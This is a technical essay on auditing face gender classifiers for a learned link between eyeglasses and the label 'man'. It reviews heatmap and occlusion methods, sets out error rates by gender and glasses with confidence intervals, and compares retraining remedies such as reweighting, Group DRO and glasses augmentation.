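In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) chose CelebA training photographs so that glasses matched the gender label 99% of the time. They then averaged the Grad-CAM heat in each of 19 regions of the face, including the glasses. The eyes, eyebrows and nose had the most heat, and the glasses ranked only sixth. In the same experiment with lipstick, the lips had the most heat.

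Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the model may have used areas near or behind the glasses because the training set was small. They also point out that a network does not have to rely on a planted cue. The low ranking of glasses could therefore mean that the model relied on them and the heat fell on neighbouring features, or that it relied on something else. An auditor who saw only the ranking couldn't tell which, and would have had little reason to suspect glasses, even though the training data was rigged to link them almost perfectly with gender.

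The opposite error is also possible. Sarridis and colleagues found high heat on eyeglasses in a gender classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset designed to balance gender and race, and called this a potential bias. But heat can fall on an object simply because it is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

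The networks in the first condition learned the shortcut, and they performed much worse when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. Yet five common heatmap methods highlighted the watermark in all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. Grad-CAM was not among the five methods, so this result may not fully apply to it. The five methods seem to have highlighted the watermark because of its sharp edges, which glasses also have.

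Grad-CAM can also highlight parts of an image that the network does not use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use the bottom 24% of its input, and Grad-CAM still highlighted objects there. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, even if later layers ignore part of the map. Networks that average each feature map before the final layers, such as a standard ResNet, should avoid this error because they treat all positions in the map alike.

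When the method works properly, a heatmap can show which region influenced an answer, but not which feature within it. Heat on the eyes could come from lashes, brows, frames or the absence of frames. Park and He give the same warning about their averaged Grad-CAM maps of a classifier for "Attractive". A heatmap also can't show how a particular feature affected the score. Heat on the eyes in a heatmap for "man" means that the region as a whole favoured "man", but the frames could have counted towards either label.

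Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise auditors to choose pictures that contain the suspected cue and explain the answer that the cue is supposed to favour. For glasses, an auditor would explain the answer "man" for faces with glasses, including those of women whom the classifier labels correctly. Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods other than Grad-CAM and found that these could detect a visible cue that the user already suspected, but could also raise false alarms about models that did not use the cue.

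To decide which models relied on a cue, they added it to pictures and measured how often the predictions changed to the associated label. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% changed and "normal" if fewer than 10% did. In the Gdańsk team's DenseNet, adding glasses changed the prediction to "man" for about 14% of women. Heatmaps that work on models that depend overwhelmingly on a cue may well miss a dependence of that size.

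Editing a face can also help show what a classifier relies on when a heatmap does not. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) tried both methods on two faces, using a gender classifier trained on FairFace. The heatmaps were "mostly inconclusive", with some heat on the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth. Edits to hairstyle and facial hair could change the predicted gender, while makeup had little effect on the one face where it was tested.

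### Covering parts of the face

Covering a region and running the classifier again tests more directly whether that region matters. The results may not agree with a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with maps made by covering patches of 2,510 photographs of everyday scenes, and found a rank correlation of only 0.254. The other heatmap methods they tried had lower correlations, such as 0.168 for guided back-propagation.

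Pew Research Center turned this technique into an online game with photographs of its own staff. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers used their most accurate gender model, which was right 90% of the time, and covered one patch of each photograph at a time, moving along a grid. They recorded where covering the photograph changed the predicted gender. In the game, described in a paper by Pew Research Center staff, the grid has 10 by 10 squares, and players try to pick, from five of them, the one that changes the model's prediction.

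Some changes in the classifier's answer were intuitive, such as those caused by covering the middle of the face. Others were "baffling", such as those caused by covering an ear or part of the forehead. There was no consistent pattern, and a patch that changed the answer for one person often had no effect for another.

Part of the confusion probably comes from recording only changes of label, which are most likely when the classifier was already unsure. Covering an ear might change the label of a man the classifier was only 52% sure about, while covering another man's eyes might lower its confidence from 99% to 60% without changing his label. Recording the confidence score for every covered square would avoid this.

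The exercise also provides little evidence about glasses, and Pew draws no conclusion about them. Each square covers a hundredth of the picture, so it can hide part of a lens but not a whole pair of glasses. A patch large enough to hide the pair would also hide the eyes and usually some of the eyebrows, so if the model's answer changed, the cause could be the hidden glasses or the hidden eyes.

Covering part of an image works better when the competing features are side by side than when one is in front of the other. Several researchers had reported that software could predict gender from iris texture. *Predicting Gender from Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems* covered the areas where eyelashes and eyelids tend to appear, leaving much of the iris visible. Accuracy fell significantly because most of the evidence had come from around the iris. The same method can't isolate a lens, since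 covering it also covers the eye behind it.

Newer versions of the test at least record the direction of the effect. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) use a model that links images and text to find the 50 pictures that best match a description, such as "smiling", and to locate the relevant area in each. They hide that area and subtract the new probability of "male" from the old one. A positive result means the hidden area had favoured "male". They fill the area using whichever of seven methods, including blur and plain white, best removes the feature.

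Even the sign of the change in score can mislead when glasses are covered, because the eyes are covered too. Suppose glasses add 1 to everyone's score for "man", and the eyes visible through clear lenses contribute 1.5 towards the correct label. Covering both lowers a man's score by 2.5, which exaggerates the effect of his glasses. It raises a woman's score by 0.5, which makes her glasses look like evidence for "woman". The average drop over equal numbers of men and women would be 1, the true effect of glasses. But men make up 79% of the people with eyeglasses in CelebA, so the average over a typical sample of them would be about 1.9.

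Photographs of the same person with and without glasses would correct this. The auditor could cover the same area in both and subtract the second effect from the first. If the photographs are otherwise alike, the two covered pictures are identical and cancel out:

$$\left[f(\text{glasses}) - f(\text{covered})\right] - \left[f(\text{bare}) - f(\text{covered})\right] = f(\text{glasses}) - f(\text{bare})$$

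The result is simply the difference between the scores with and without glasses, which the auditor could have measured without covering anything.

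## Measuring errors by gender and glasses together

To measure how often a classifier mislabels real people who wear glasses, an auditor needs photographs labelled for both gender and glasses, and a separate error rate for each of the four combinations. The tests so far measure only how a classifier responds when someone adds, removes or hides a pair of glasses.

### The four-group table

In this hypothetical audit, the test set is as large as the Gdańsk team's, and glasses are as common in it as in the team's training photographs.

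| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with glasses | 650 | 7 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Men without glasses | 5,158 | 155 | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Women with glasses | 84 | 13 | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Women without glasses | 5,757 | 173 | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Everyone | 11,649 | 348 | 3.0% | 97.0% |

The worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure among the four groups, 84.5%. The overall accuracy of 97.0% gives no hint of it.

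Splitting the results by one attribute at a time doesn't reveal the problem either. The error rate is 3.2% for women and 2.8% for men, a difference most readers would consider small. It is 2.7% for people with glasses and 3.0% for people without, so glasses seem to help. This is because 650 of the 734 people with glasses are men, and the classifier does especially well on men with glasses.

The real counts are just as uneven. Women with glasses account for 334 of the 47,009 Gdańsk training photographs. If a classifier got all of them wrong instead of all of them right, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.7 percentage points and its accuracy on women by 1.4 points, but its worst-group accuracy would fall to zero.

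Two error-rate gaps summarise the table. Writing $e$ for the error rate in a group,

$$G_W = e_{\text{women, glasses}} - e_{\text{women, none}}, \qquad G_M = e_{\text{men, glasses}} - e_{\text{men, none}}$$

In the example, $G_W$ is 12.5 points and $G_M$ is −1.9 points. The opposite signs suggest that the classifier treats glasses as evidence for "man", which should increase errors on women who wear them and reduce errors on men who do. If glasses merely hid useful parts of the face, errors should usually rise for both women and men.

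It is only a clue that glasses cause the errors, because women photographed in glasses may also be older or wear less makeup than women photographed without them. A flip test on the same photographs is still needed to find out.

### Small groups and wrong labels

The group that matters most is also the smallest, so its accuracy needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well for small groups and for accuracies near 100%. If the classifier gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ photographs right, the limits are

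$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For the 84 women with glasses, the interval runs from 75% to 91%. For the 5,757 women without, it runs from 96.5% to 97.4%.

The gap between two groups needs its own interval. If the error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their Wilson limits are $l_1, u_1$ and $l_2, u_2$, the gap lies between

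$$(e_1 - e_2) - \sqrt{(e_1-l_1)^2 + (u_2-e_2)^2} \quad \text{and} \quad (e_1 - e_2) + \sqrt{(u_1-e_1)^2 + (e_2-l_2)^2}$$

For women this gives 6 to 22 points. The gap is almost certainly real, but its size is very uncertain.

To measure an accuracy of about 85% to within 5 points, an auditor needs roughly 200 women with glasses. A random sample with the Gdańsk proportions would need about 14,000 women to include that many. Deliberately looking for women with glasses takes much less work, and the auditor can then weight each group by its real share when computing overall accuracy.

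As with McNemar's test, the formulas understate the uncertainty when the data include several photographs of the same person. The usual remedy is to draw many random samples of people, including all of each person's photographs, and measure how much the error rate varies between samples.

Using more groups makes the accuracy in the worst group harder to interpret. Dividing 84 women by four categories of skin tone leaves about 21 in each, and with dozens of groups that small, a classifier will do badly on one by chance. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of gender classifiers, used groups that combine demographic labels with context or appearance. An ordinary Vision Transformer was 98.7% accurate on CelebA overall and 90.57% accurate in the worst group. On FairFace, it was 93.0% accurate overall and 71.4% accurate in the worst group.

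One of the retraining methods in the same audit raised the worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 90.57% to 92.45%. Those percentages match 48 and 49 correct answers out of 53, so the method may have classified only one more photograph correctly. The 95% confidence interval for 48 out of 53 runs from 80% to 96%.

Wrong glasses labels cause a different problem. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on a method for finding distinctive features in sets of images, checked 3,437 FFHQ photographs that Microsoft's Azure Face API had labelled for eyewear and corrected 125 of the labels (3.6%). The software had mistaken some face paint and hat-brim shadows for sunglasses, and in some other photographs it had confused reading glasses with sunglasses.

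A few false positives can badly distort the measured error rate of a small group. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of the 5,757 women without glasses as wearing them. That adds 58 women to the group of 84 women with glasses, and the classifier gets nearly all of the added women right because they are not wearing glasses. The group's error rate falls from 15.5% to about 10%, so the audit understates the problem. Auditors should therefore check every photograph in the smallest group by eye.

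### Who wears glasses outside the photo collections

The photo collections might lead someone to think that glasses are mainly worn by men. Official figures for the United States show the opposite. Lamuda, Wittenborn and Rein (2021), in *NHIS Summary Data Report for the Vision & Eye Health Surveillance System*, analysed a large household survey for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency:

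| US adults | Wear glasses (2014–15) | Have trouble seeing even with glasses or contact lenses (2016–17) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Women | 66.4% | 12.5% |
| Aged 18–39 | 42.6% | 6.8% |
| Aged 40–64 | 67.4% | 12.0% |
| Aged 65–84 | 83.5% | 14.4% |
| Aged 85 and over | 84.9% | 23.1% |

More than 33,000 people answered the question about glasses, and the confidence intervals for men and women extend only about one percentage point either way. The difference starts early. In 2019, 48.2% of girls aged 12 to 17 wore glasses or contact lenses, compared with 35.3% of boys, according to the CDC.

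The class ratio, the share of men wearing glasses divided by the share of women, is 0.83 (55.3/66.4) in the adult survey, 7.8 in the Gdańsk photographs and about 5 in CelebA. Men wear glasses in the Gdańsk photographs about a fifth as often as in the survey, and women about a forty-sixth as often. Nobody has established why, but actresses may wear contact lenses or take their glasses off for the camera.

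The comparison is rough because the survey did not ask what people wear in photographs. CDC's *Case Definitions* words the question as "Do you wear glasses?", so someone who needs them only for reading would presumably answer yes. YouGov's *Why most Americans prefer glasses over contact lenses* describes a poll that asked about prescription glasses and contact lenses separately. In that poll, 49% of women and 46% of men wear only glasses, and another 14% of women and 10% of men switch between the two. On any of these measures, women wear glasses at least as often as men.

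If people's photographs matched the survey, glasses would be slight evidence that a face belonged to a woman, so a classifier trained on the Gdańsk photographs would adjust its answer in the wrong direction. As calculated earlier, the weight that a glasses-only model learns from those photographs reduces its average penalty only where men are at least 72% of the people in glasses. At the survey rates, with equal numbers of men and women, men would be 45% of the people in glasses.

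The invented audit shows how much the difference could matter. Keep the four error rates as they are, and change only how many people wear glasses:

| Share wearing glasses | Error rate for women | Error rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| As in the Gdańsk photographs | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Half the survey rates | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| The survey rates | 11.3% | 1.9% |

The same classifier goes from having nearly equal error rates for women and men to mislabeling women about six times as often as men. The invented error rate for women with glasses is plausible, since between 11% and 13% of women lost a correct label from DenseNet when the Gdańsk team pasted glasses on their faces. However, real glasses on ordinary people might have a larger or smaller effect than pasted ones on celebrities.

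### Which women would be most affected

A classifier that treated glasses as a sign of being male would make more errors mainly on women photographed in glasses, especially those whose faces already left it unsure. It would make slightly fewer errors on men in glasses and slightly more on men without them.

Older women may be at particular risk of being misclassified as men. Women wear glasses more often than men, and older people more often than younger ones, so we expect the rate among older women to be very high, although Lamuda and colleagues don't break their figures down by sex and age together. Age itself may also add to the risk. Park and He found that signs of age in CelebA tend to occur with the label "Male", so a classifier trained on it could treat wrinkles or grey hair as weak evidence for "man".

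Suppose the rest of a woman's face gives odds of 20 to 1 for "woman". If signs of age halve those odds and glasses divide them by 7.8, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, a probability of 56%. A younger woman with glasses and the same starting odds would have a probability of 72%.

But the two cues may not combine so simply. With the lower multiplier of 3 from the earlier example of older faces, the same woman would be at 77%, and her classification would be less likely to flip than the younger woman's. No published test has measured the flip rate for older women separately. That would require dividing the four groups by age and running the flip test in each.

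A woman who can't read the screen without her glasses may not be able to take them off for a photograph or an automated gate, unlike someone who wears them for fashion. Women also report more trouble seeing than men do, even with correction, so contact lenses wouldn't solve the problem for many women with poor eyesight. This too is an inference about exposure, since nobody has tested a gender classifier on photographs of people with known visual impairments.

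### What audits have found so far

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) popularized measuring errors for combinations of groups. The study sorted photographs by gender and skin type and tested commercial gender classifiers on each combination. Darker-skinned women had the highest error rates, up to 34.7% for one classifier. The study also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of face photographs and 86.2% of another, so an average over either collection would be a poor measure of errors on darker-skinned people.

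Their study didn't examine glasses, and its figures come from products that are now many years old. Its design is still useful for a glasses audit because it measured errors for combinations of gender and skin type. The worst-served group was one of those combinations, rather than all women or all people with darker skin. In the invented table above, the worst-served group is likewise a combination of gender and glasses.

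Later work shows that crossed groups matter even when the training data look balanced. For *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani adapted five networks to gender classification using FairFace photographs. Some of the networks were more accurate on men and others on women, but all five did worst on Black women, with an average accuracy of 74.9%.

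Balancing a dataset by demographic group also does not control for glasses. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru and Sinshaw (2025) built a training set of real photographs balanced across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. Training on it more than halved the largest gap between racial groups in one measure of accuracy, compared with the next-best dataset. But a dataset can have equal numbers of men and women of every age and race and still show far more men than women in glasses.

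#### An observation about glasses without a test

Among these audits, *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (Wu, Protopapas and colleagues, 2020) comments most directly on glasses. The researchers trained classifiers with a third, non-binary class, and their best model classified 90.4% of 1,260 test photographs correctly. Looking through its errors, they noticed that people wearing glasses or heavy makeup were more likely to be misclassified.

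They mention this impression in their discussion of limitations but give no count of glasses among the 121 errors or the 1,139 correct answers. If 24 of the 121 errors involved glasses, for example, that would suggest a problem only if fewer than one in five of the correct answers did. The photographs also came from collections with just 168 and 67 people, so a few people in glasses who appear repeatedly could create the same impression.

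Even if the pattern is real, it could come from glasses hiding the eyes. Wu, Protopapas and colleagues describe glasses and makeup as "masks on face", which suggests they had this explanation in mind. They don't report whether women in glasses were labelled "man", which is the error we would expect if the classifier treated glasses as a sign that someone is a man.

Their fairness measure also has a weakness that a glasses audit should avoid. They divide the accuracy of the worst group by that of the best, and treat a result below 80% as a sign of disparate impact, meaning that a system disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. The invented classifier above would pass, because 84.5/98.9 is 85%, yet its error rate for women with glasses is 14 times its rate for men with glasses. When most accuracies are above 90%, a ratio of error rates shows the differences between groups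 much more clearly.

#### Recent gaps on generated faces

Large differences between men and women persist in some open classifiers. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their prompts specified race and gender, and most added a word such as "happy" or "unintelligent". They then ran three gender classifiers on the faces. These are the accuracies for the newer version:

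| Classifier | Men, no added word | Women, no added word | "Unhappy" women |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 89.8% | 83.0% | 12.3% |
| DeepFace | 100% | 76.5% | 9.7% |
| FairFace | 100% | 99.8% | 88.7% or more |

InsightFace labelled only 1% of the "unhappy" Black women correctly. FairFace did much better throughout, so errors on this scale are not unavoidable.

Doh and colleagues noticed that the newer generator drew "unhappy" people, and women in particular, as older, less groomed and without makeup. This offers some indirect support for the idea that age and missing makeup make women more likely to be misclassified. But the faces' expressions also changed, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. It also treated the gender in the prompt as the correct answer, though the generator may have drawn some faces that people would find ambiguous.

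The study did not vary glasses, but a generator may well put them on some kinds of faces more than others. Someone with access to the images could count the faces with glasses and then fill in the four-group table for each classifier.

### An experiment that balanced eyewear

One study did change how often glasses appeared with a label, though the label was sexual orientation. The thesis *A Replication Study* tested whether software could tell gay people from straight people in dating-site photographs, a capability it describes as dangerous for gay people. Critics of an earlier study had suggested that such software might rely on grooming and accessories. Their survey of 8,000 Americans found that gay men and women were more likely than straight men to report wearing glasses.

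The main model predicted sexual orientation from numerical features produced by a face-recognition network. Its performance was measured by AUC, which for men is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen gay man as more likely to be gay than a randomly chosen straight man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

To control for eyewear, the author selected 965 photographs for each of four groups, gay and straight men with and without eyewear. In this set, eyewear no longer gave any information about orientation. The author then trained and tested the model again:

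| Photographs of each man | AUC with the original data | AUC with eyewear balanced |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

(The thesis gives 0.66 in one summary and 0.67 in the detailed results.) The model's performance barely fell, so eyewear can't have been essential to its success. The smaller training set alone could explain the drop.

This shows that a model can do the task about as well without using eyewear, but not whether the original model used eyewear when it could. A gender classifier could have nearly the same accuracy with and without the glasses cue and still mislabel many women who wear glasses. Checking for that would have required adding eyewear to photographs and running the original model on them.

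The thesis includes a small test of this kind, in which three people each posed for two portraits, one with eyewear and one without. The model gave both portraits of each person the same label. But head angle, makeup and facial hair also changed between portraits, and six portraits are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The experiment left women out because too few photographs of straight women showed eyewear to build a balanced set (4%, compared with 20% for straight men). An audit of gender classification will have the same problem if it relies on photographs that are already available.

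### Equal error rates and counterfactual fairness

The four-group table and the flip test correspond to two different definitions of fairness. Let $Y$ be the gender label, $\hat Y$ the prediction, and $A$ whether the person wears glasses. Equalized odds requires that, for each gender label, the classifier is equally accurate with and without glasses:

$$P(\hat Y = y' \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat Y = y' \mid A=1, Y=y)$$

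Counterfactual fairness requires a classifier to give each person the same prediction with and without glasses when nothing else changes. The flip rate measures how far it falls short. For equalized odds, the usual measure is the larger of $|G_W|$ and $|G_M|$, which is 12.5 points in the invented audit.

A classifier can satisfy the second definition and fail the first. For example, a classifier might ignore glasses completely but mislabel 2% of women with makeup and 12% of women without it. If 80% of women without glasses wear makeup but only 40% of women with glasses do, the error rates for the two groups are 4% and 8%, respectively. The flip rate is zero, but the error rate is twice as high for women with glasses.

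A classifier might also rely on glasses yet have equal error rates in a particular test set, because the women who wear glasses in that set happen to have long hair, which offsets the effect of the glasses. The classifier would still fail on women in glasses with short hair.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested whether counterfactual fairness and group fairness occur together. They varied sex rather than glasses, using an image editor to change features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline in CelebA photographs. Human reviewers discarded the bad edits, leaving 230 images. The classifiers had to tell whether a person was blond, so sex should not have affected their answers.

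| Training method | Predictions that changed when sex-related features changed | Largest error-rate gap between men and women | Predictions that changed when hair length changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Penalty for treating a photograph and its edited copy differently | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Imitating an ordinary model's average response to both copies | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

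The penalty cut the flips from 10.3% to 2.5%, as intended, but the gap in error rates grew. Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length. Hair length correlates with sex in the photographs, but the edits didn't change it, so the classifier could become insensitive to jaws and beards while relying more on hair. The third method reduced that reliance and also narrowed the gap.

They also proved a limit on how large the gap can be. For a classifier that is counterfactually fair with respect to $A$, the gap is at most

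$$\sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y=y)\ \max_{X_G,\,X_G'} \left|P(\hat Y=y' \mid X_Y, X_G) - P(\hat Y=y' \mid X_Y, X_G')\right|$$

Here $X_Y$ is the part of the picture that shows the label, and $X_G$ is the part that shows some third attribute, such as hair length. The formula measures how much the prediction can change when only the third attribute changes. If the classifier ignores that attribute, the limit is zero and the two definitions of fairness agree.

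For glasses, the third attribute could be makeup, hair or age. The proof doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes that the sensitive attribute is unrelated to the label, and glasses and gender are clearly related in the photo collections. But the makeup example shows that the same separation can occur. Teaching a classifier to ignore glasses could make it rely more on makeup, so women who wear glasses without makeup might gain little.

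An audit should therefore report both measures. A high flip rate is evidence that the classifier reacts to glasses, even if the error rates match. If the classifier makes more errors on women in glasses but almost none of their labels flip, the auditor should look for another cause in those photographs.

### The objection that glasses are not a protected characteristic

Discrimination law generally protects characteristics such as sex, race, age and disability, but not usually wearing glasses. So someone could argue that a classifier's errors on people with glasses are a quality problem, like its errors on blurred photographs.

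A glasses shortcut makes a classifier worse for women in glasses and better for men in glasses, so it harms people because of the combination of glasses and sex. The objection would have some force if glasses caused errors equally for everyone. With the survey's rates of glasses wearing, the invented classifier's error rate was 11.3% for women and 1.9% for men. An auditor can report this difference between the sexes without treating people with glasses as a protected group.

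Age and disability give weaker support. More than four in five Americans over 65 wear glasses, so errors on people with glasses would fall disproportionately on older people. Poor eyesight is a disability for only a minority of people who wear glasses, and American and British disability law generally disregard poor sight that ordinary glasses correct. The concern is stronger for people who have trouble seeing even with their glasses. CDC's *QuickStats* (2020) reports that in 2018, 19.3% of adults below the poverty line had some difficulty seeing even when wearing glasses, compared with 11.3% of those with incomes more than four times that level.

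Auditors should measure how a disability affects a classifier rather than assume it. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that two commercial systems were about 7 and 4 percentage points less accurate at labelling the gender of people with Down syndrome than of a comparison group. Amazon's system mislabelled some of the men with Down syndrome but none of the women. A glasses shortcut would produce the opposite pattern, so an audit that pooled people with different disabilities could miss both problems.

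## Training a classifier to ignore glasses

Engineers who find that a classifier relies on glasses can retrain it. All the usual methods need gender labels. Some also need glasses labels for every training photograph, while others need them for only a few hundred photographs or for none. Glasses are easier to label than most cues because a detector can do most of the labeling.

### When every photograph has a glasses label

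The simplest remedy is to discard photographs until men and women wear glasses equally often. In the Gdańsk collection, engineers could reach a class ratio of 1 by removing 2,351 of the 2,659 photographs of men with glasses, or only 5% of the collection. But just 642 faces with glasses would remain, so the network would train on few faces with partly covered eyes.

Reweighting keeps every photograph and changes how much each one counts. If the penalty for each woman with glasses counts 8.64 times, the 334 women have the same effect as 2,886, and the weighted share of women with glasses matches the share of men:

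$$\frac{8.64 \times 334}{8.64 \times 334 + 22909} \approx \frac{2659}{23766} \approx 11.2\%$$

A model whose only input was whether a face had glasses would then give every face a 48% probability of being a man's, with or without glasses.

Both remedies correct the ratio for the collection as a whole, but the ratio can still be wrong within part of the collection. If the women with glasses are mostly old and the men with glasses are not, glasses remain evidence for "man" among younger faces. Engineers who have age labels should therefore correct the ratio within each age group too.

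Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Instead of the average penalty over all photographs, it minimises the average penalty in whichever group currently has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_g \ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ is the number of photographs in group $g$, and the groups are the four combinations of gender and glasses. In practice, the software keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. After each training step, it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current average penalty and $\eta$ is a small constant, then rescales the group weights to add up to 1.

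If $\eta$ is 0.01 and the penalty on women with glasses is 0.5 higher than on the other groups, their weight relative to the others grows by half a percent per step. If the gap in penalties never closed, this relative weight would be about 150 times as large after 1,000 steps.

Reweighting and Group DRO both fail if the network memorises the 334 women with glasses. Its loss on them is then almost zero, even when multiplied by a large weight, and the network can still treat glasses as a sign of a man in new photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe early stopping and a heavy penalty on large network weights as the usual precautions for Group DRO. Engineers can also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, so that small groups count for more. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.055 for women with glasses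 and 0.007 for women without them.

### When only a few hundred photographs have one

Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, needs glasses labels only for a small balanced set:

1. Set some photographs aside before training, including plenty of women with glasses.
2. Train the network on the rest in the ordinary way.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer.
4. Refit that layer on equal numbers of set-aside photographs from each of the four groups.

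The last layer computes a weighted sum,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j v_j h_j(x)$$

where each $h_j$ is a feature that the earlier layers have learned to detect and $v_j$ is its weight. The method assumes that the network has learned useful features, such as the shape of the jaw, and merely gives glasses too much weight. Glasses don't predict gender in the balanced set, so refitting should move their weight towards zero. It helps less if one feature responds to both dark frames and heavy eyebrows, because the last layer can't change the weight of one without the other.

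The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. If the Gdańsk team set aside half of its women with glasses, it could use 167 photographs from each group, or 668 in total. To find 167 women with glasses by checking photographs at random, the team would have to look through about 11,600 photographs of women, so a detector is useful even here.

Engineers can also use a few labelled photographs to find how the network represents glasses internally. They take the average representation of photographs of women with glasses and subtract the average for women without glasses. The difference, $v$, is a direction that represents glasses. They use only women because, in this collection, the difference between everyone with glasses and everyone without them would also include masculine features.

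A method called P-ClArC deletes each face's component along $v$. A related one, RR-ClArC, leaves the representation $a$ alone and retrains the network with an extra penalty:

$$L + \lambda\left(\nabla_a f \cdot v\right)^2$$

The term in brackets measures how fast the score changes as a face moves in the direction of glasses, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages that change.

### When no photograph has one

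Some methods try to identify the neglected groups automatically. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then uses the examples it got wrong as a stand-in for those groups and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. This approach is poorly suited to glasses. In the invented audit above, women with glasses account for only 13 of the 348 errors, so about 96% of the extra weight would go to other people.

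Delzer and Bender tried a different approach, grouping photographs by the similarity of their heatmaps. They applied it to classifiers that had learned to use gender as a cue for blond hair. The software often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender, and the researchers couldn't get usable labels from it.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, uses a person's judgements about edited pictures instead of labels. An image generator changes each photograph slightly so that the classifier's answer flips, and the person judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the generator gives a woman glasses and the classifier switches to "man", the judge says that she is still a woman. Her edited picture then joins the training set with its original label, as another example of a woman with glasses.

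Engineers who already suspect that a classifier relies on glasses can skip the search for spurious cues and use targeted data augmentation, which adds glasses at random to the training photographs of both men and women. This method doesn't require a record of who was already wearing them.

### What happened when the Gdańsk team added glasses

Each time a photograph came up in training, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues pasted a pair of glasses onto it with probability $p$, regardless of its gender label. They used 30 pairs for training and different pairs for testing, so the networks had never seen the test glasses.

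The pasted pairs dilute the real ones. The class ratio that the network encounters becomes

$$\frac{p + (1-p)\times 0.1119}{p + (1-p)\times 0.0144}$$

which falls from 7.8 without augmentation to 1.28 when $p$ is 0.25, and to 1.10 when $p$ is 0.5. Adding glasses to a quarter of the images therefore removes most of the statistical reason to associate them with men.

The team trained each network with four values of $p$. These are the results for the value that gave the fewest flips, with the counts derived from the published totals and percentages:

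| Network | Best $p$ | Flip rate | "Woman" to "man" | "Man" to "woman" | F1 on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.25 | 7.80% → 2.02% | 818 → 104 | 91 → 132 | 96.90 → 96.95 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 0.75 | 6.88% → 2.04% | 631 → 145 | 170 → 93 | 96.41 → 96.66 |
| ViT | 1 | 2.25% → 1.24% | 232 → 109 | 30 → 35 | 97.69 → 97.34 |

Flips fell 3.8-fold for DenseNet, 3.3-fold for EfficientNet and 1.8-fold for ViT, with little change in ordinary accuracy. These figures slightly overstate the method's benefit, because each is the best of four results, selected using the test photographs. At $p = 0.5$, which the article recommends as generally the best compromise, the reductions were 3.2-fold, 2.9-fold and 1.6-fold. The article reports no repeated training runs, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

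For DenseNet, the overall flip rate understates the benefit to women. Flips from "woman" to "man" fell almost eightfold, while flips in the other direction rose. The remaining flips split 44% to 56%, and McNemar's statistic is 3.4, just below the significance threshold of 3.84. We would expect roughly this if DenseNet no longer treated glasses as evidence for "man" and the remaining flips came mostly from occlusion. DenseNet could still give glasses a small weight if covering the eyes causes more errors on men.

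ViT responded differently. With glasses on a quarter of its training images, 86% of its remaining flips still went from "woman" to "man". This was about 160 photographs, compared with 104 for DenseNet, even though ViT had been much less affected before retraining. Either ViT still treated glasses as a male cue, or covering the eyes caused more errors on women, perhaps because it hid their makeup. The bar and lensless-frame controls described earlier could distinguish between these explanations.

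ViT had its fewest flips when every training image had pasted glasses ($p = 1$), but that setting is hard to justify. The training data then includes no faces without pasted glasses, so training can't teach the network to give the same answer with and without them. For example, DenseNet's F1 score on unaltered photographs fell from 96.9 to 93.4 at $p = 1$, which means roughly twice as many errors. It scored slightly higher, 94.1, when the test faces also had pasted glasses.

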